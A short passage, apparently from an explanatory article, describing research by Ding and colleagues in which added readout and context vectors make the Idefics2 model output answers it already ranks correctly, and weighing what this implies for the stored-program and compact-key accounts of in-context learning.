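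Ding and colleagues found something similar with questions about images. Without an added vector, Idefics2 often ranked the correct answer first among the possible answers for the task but almost never gave it. Adding the readout vector alone was enough to make the model answer. The context vector alone improved the ranking but rarely changed the output, and the two together worked best. Ding and colleagues conclude that the vectors mainly bring out answers the model already holds.

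That conclusion favours the stored-program reading, at least on these tasks, because the vectors make existing knowledge available and don't seem to supply a new procedure. It gives less support to the idea that a prompt forms one compact key. The pair that outperformed 15 demonstrations came from training on labelled answers, and half of it acts while the model is processing the query, before the model has produced a final state from which a task vector could be extracted.
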